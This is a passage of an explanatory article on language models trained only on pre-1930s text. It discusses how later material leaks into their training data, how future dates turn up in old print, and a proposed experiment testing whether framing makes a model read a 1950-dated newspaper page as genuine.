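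### Leaks from the future

Vintage models also know some things from after their cutoffs. When Levine and colleagues asked an early 7-billion-parameter version of talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also knows some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to filter out anachronistic documents, but it missed some. Later material can get in through modern books misdated in the catalogue or new introductions to old books.

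Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to library records, which may date a journal by the year of its first volume. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume describing the new republic of Czechoslovakia passed a filter meant to exclude text from after 1913. An earlier version of TypewriterLM could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

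Direct questions find few such leaks. Luo and colleagues asked each assistant to explain an event and give its year. Talkie got both right for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none of the 1,025 after it, though its answers showed some knowledge of 0.9% of the later events. The better TypewriterLM assistant got both right for 6.2% of the earlier events and one of the 1,168 later ones. But since these models couldn't answer correctly about most events before their cutoffs, their training data may also contain plenty of leaked text that such questions miss. Liu knew of late material in the training data, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic, but none of the tests on the model could detect it.

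If later text leaks into the training data, a correct statement about 1950 may be recalled rather than predicted, as in forecasting tests on modern models. A few real pages from 1950 would also teach the model that such pages exist, making it more likely to read a prompt dated 1950 as genuine than a model trained without leaks. Evans thinks some leakage is unavoidable even with perfect dates, because later generations decide which old texts to keep.

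### Future dates in old print

A vintage model's training data would include future dates even if it contained no modern text. While checking the Polish collection for modern text, Kocur found a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968, a 1911 law on canals with cost estimates from 1923 onwards, and a 1905 comic story set in 1953. American newspapers also printed future dates. Gizmodo's *“Just Imagine” Pictures Life and Love 50 Years From Today (1930)* reproduces a *Syracuse Herald* article in which New Yorkers of 1980 take the film *Just Imagine* off a dusty shelf to see how well it predicted their time.

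The story supports the fiction reading. The loan is a real document, but it only mentions 1968 and isn't dated to that year. Kocur also found many dates that the scanning software had misread, such as 1989 for 1289 in an encyclopedia. Such errors support the misdated reading and are probably more common in scanned books than on web pages. A vintage model could therefore put more weight on a wrong date, and less on fiction, than a modern one would.

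No one appears to have published a test that gives a vintage model a document dated after its cutoff and examines the genre of the continuation. The closest thing is a set of chats with talkie, reported in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Talkie predicted that by 2026 Europe would have a billion inhabitants and steamships would link London and New York in ten days. It described a second world war as unlikely, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but warned of possible conflicts between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia.

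These are open forecasts by an assistant, so they don't show how the base model would continue a page from 2026. They do show another difficulty, which is that talkie's training text covers a long period, and its answer to a question with no other date may draw on any part of it. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so the future talkie describes has slower crossings than 1930 did.

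### A newspaper from 1950

The missing experiment would use the base version of talkie and two sets of openings, one from real newspaper articles of 1950 and the other from 1920s stories set in 1950. The stories would have to be absent from talkie's training data, since otherwise it could reproduce them from memory. Every opening would carry a 1950 date and appear once on its own and once with framing tricks, such as a masthead, a library stamp and a notice from a rival paper about the same issue. The tricks must not contain facts from the article, because those facts would make the rest of the article easier to predict however the model interpreted it.

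Researchers would then measure the probability talkie assigns to the true continuation. This is better than judging what talkie writes, because it is a weak writer. In *Chronologic*, talkie did best among the open-weight models when the test compared the probabilities of authentic period answers and false ones. But when models had to write their own answers, the historical models couldn't compete with commercial systems. A clumsy continuation of a 1950 page might therefore reflect talkie's poor writing more than its interpretation of the page.

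If $S$ is the average surprise, the effect of the tricks is:

$$F = \big[S_{\text{news}}(\text{plain}) - S_{\text{news}}(\text{tricks})\big] - \big[S_{\text{story}}(\text{plain}) - S_{\text{story}}(\text{tricks})\big]$$

Suppose the tricks lower the surprise at real news from 1.50 to 1.45 bits per byte and raise the surprise at the stories from 1.30 to 1.33. Then $F$ is 0.08, and the model has moved away from fiction. If the tricks lower both by 0.05, $F$ is zero, and the extra text has only improved prediction in general. Comparing each continuation with itself mostly cancels out the effects of new words and bad scans. If the effect typically varies by 0.2 bits per byte from one document to the next, detecting an $F$ of 0.04 would take about 400 documents of each kind.

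A positive $F$ still wouldn't prove that talkie treats the page as a real one from 1950, because the tricks might have made it treat the page as a real 1929 newspaper with the wrong year. Researchers could distinguish these cases by changing single facts. For example, an article could describe India as a republic, which it became in January 1950, or as a country under British rule. If the odds of "republic" rise when the heading changes from 1929 to 1950, the date has affected the model's picture of the world. That could also happen in a story, so the test needs both newspaper pages and stories. It should also avoid the United Nations and anything else that talkie is known to have learned about from leaks.

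The four views predict different results, though not on every measure. The table includes a version of talkie that developers would have to retrain with a reliable date tag on every document.

| View | Framing tricks on the existing talkie | Retrained talkie with a 1950 tag | Facts about 1950 in a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction is the correct reading | $F$ near zero | Still treats the page as fiction | No clear prediction |
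| A convincing prompt is enough | $F$ well above zero, and larger with more independent evidence | No retraining needed | No clear prediction |
| Only training can fix it | $F$ near zero | Real news becomes more probable and fiction less so | Less accurate than on a page the model takes as genuine |
| A story can carry a forecast | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | About as accurate as in a newspaper |

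Tests on the existing talkie can't distinguish the first view from the third, since both predict that the tricks will fail. Distinguishing them would require the retrained version. Besides date labels, Evans suggests *forking*, in which developers train a model on text up to a certain year, copy it and train only one copy on later text. Testing a copy trained on newspapers from 1931 to 1950 would show how strongly a 1950 heading changes the model's predictions when its training data gives good reason to treat the date as real.

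Small versions would be cheap, since Kocur trained all three Polish models for about $104. But a small model may be unable to make useful predictions about 1950 under any prompt, and then every view would predict the same poor result. The experiment should therefore start with articles from 1931 and 1932 and move forward a few years at a time. If talkie can't distinguish true from false claims about 1932, its failure on 1950 wouldn't show whether it treated the page as fiction.
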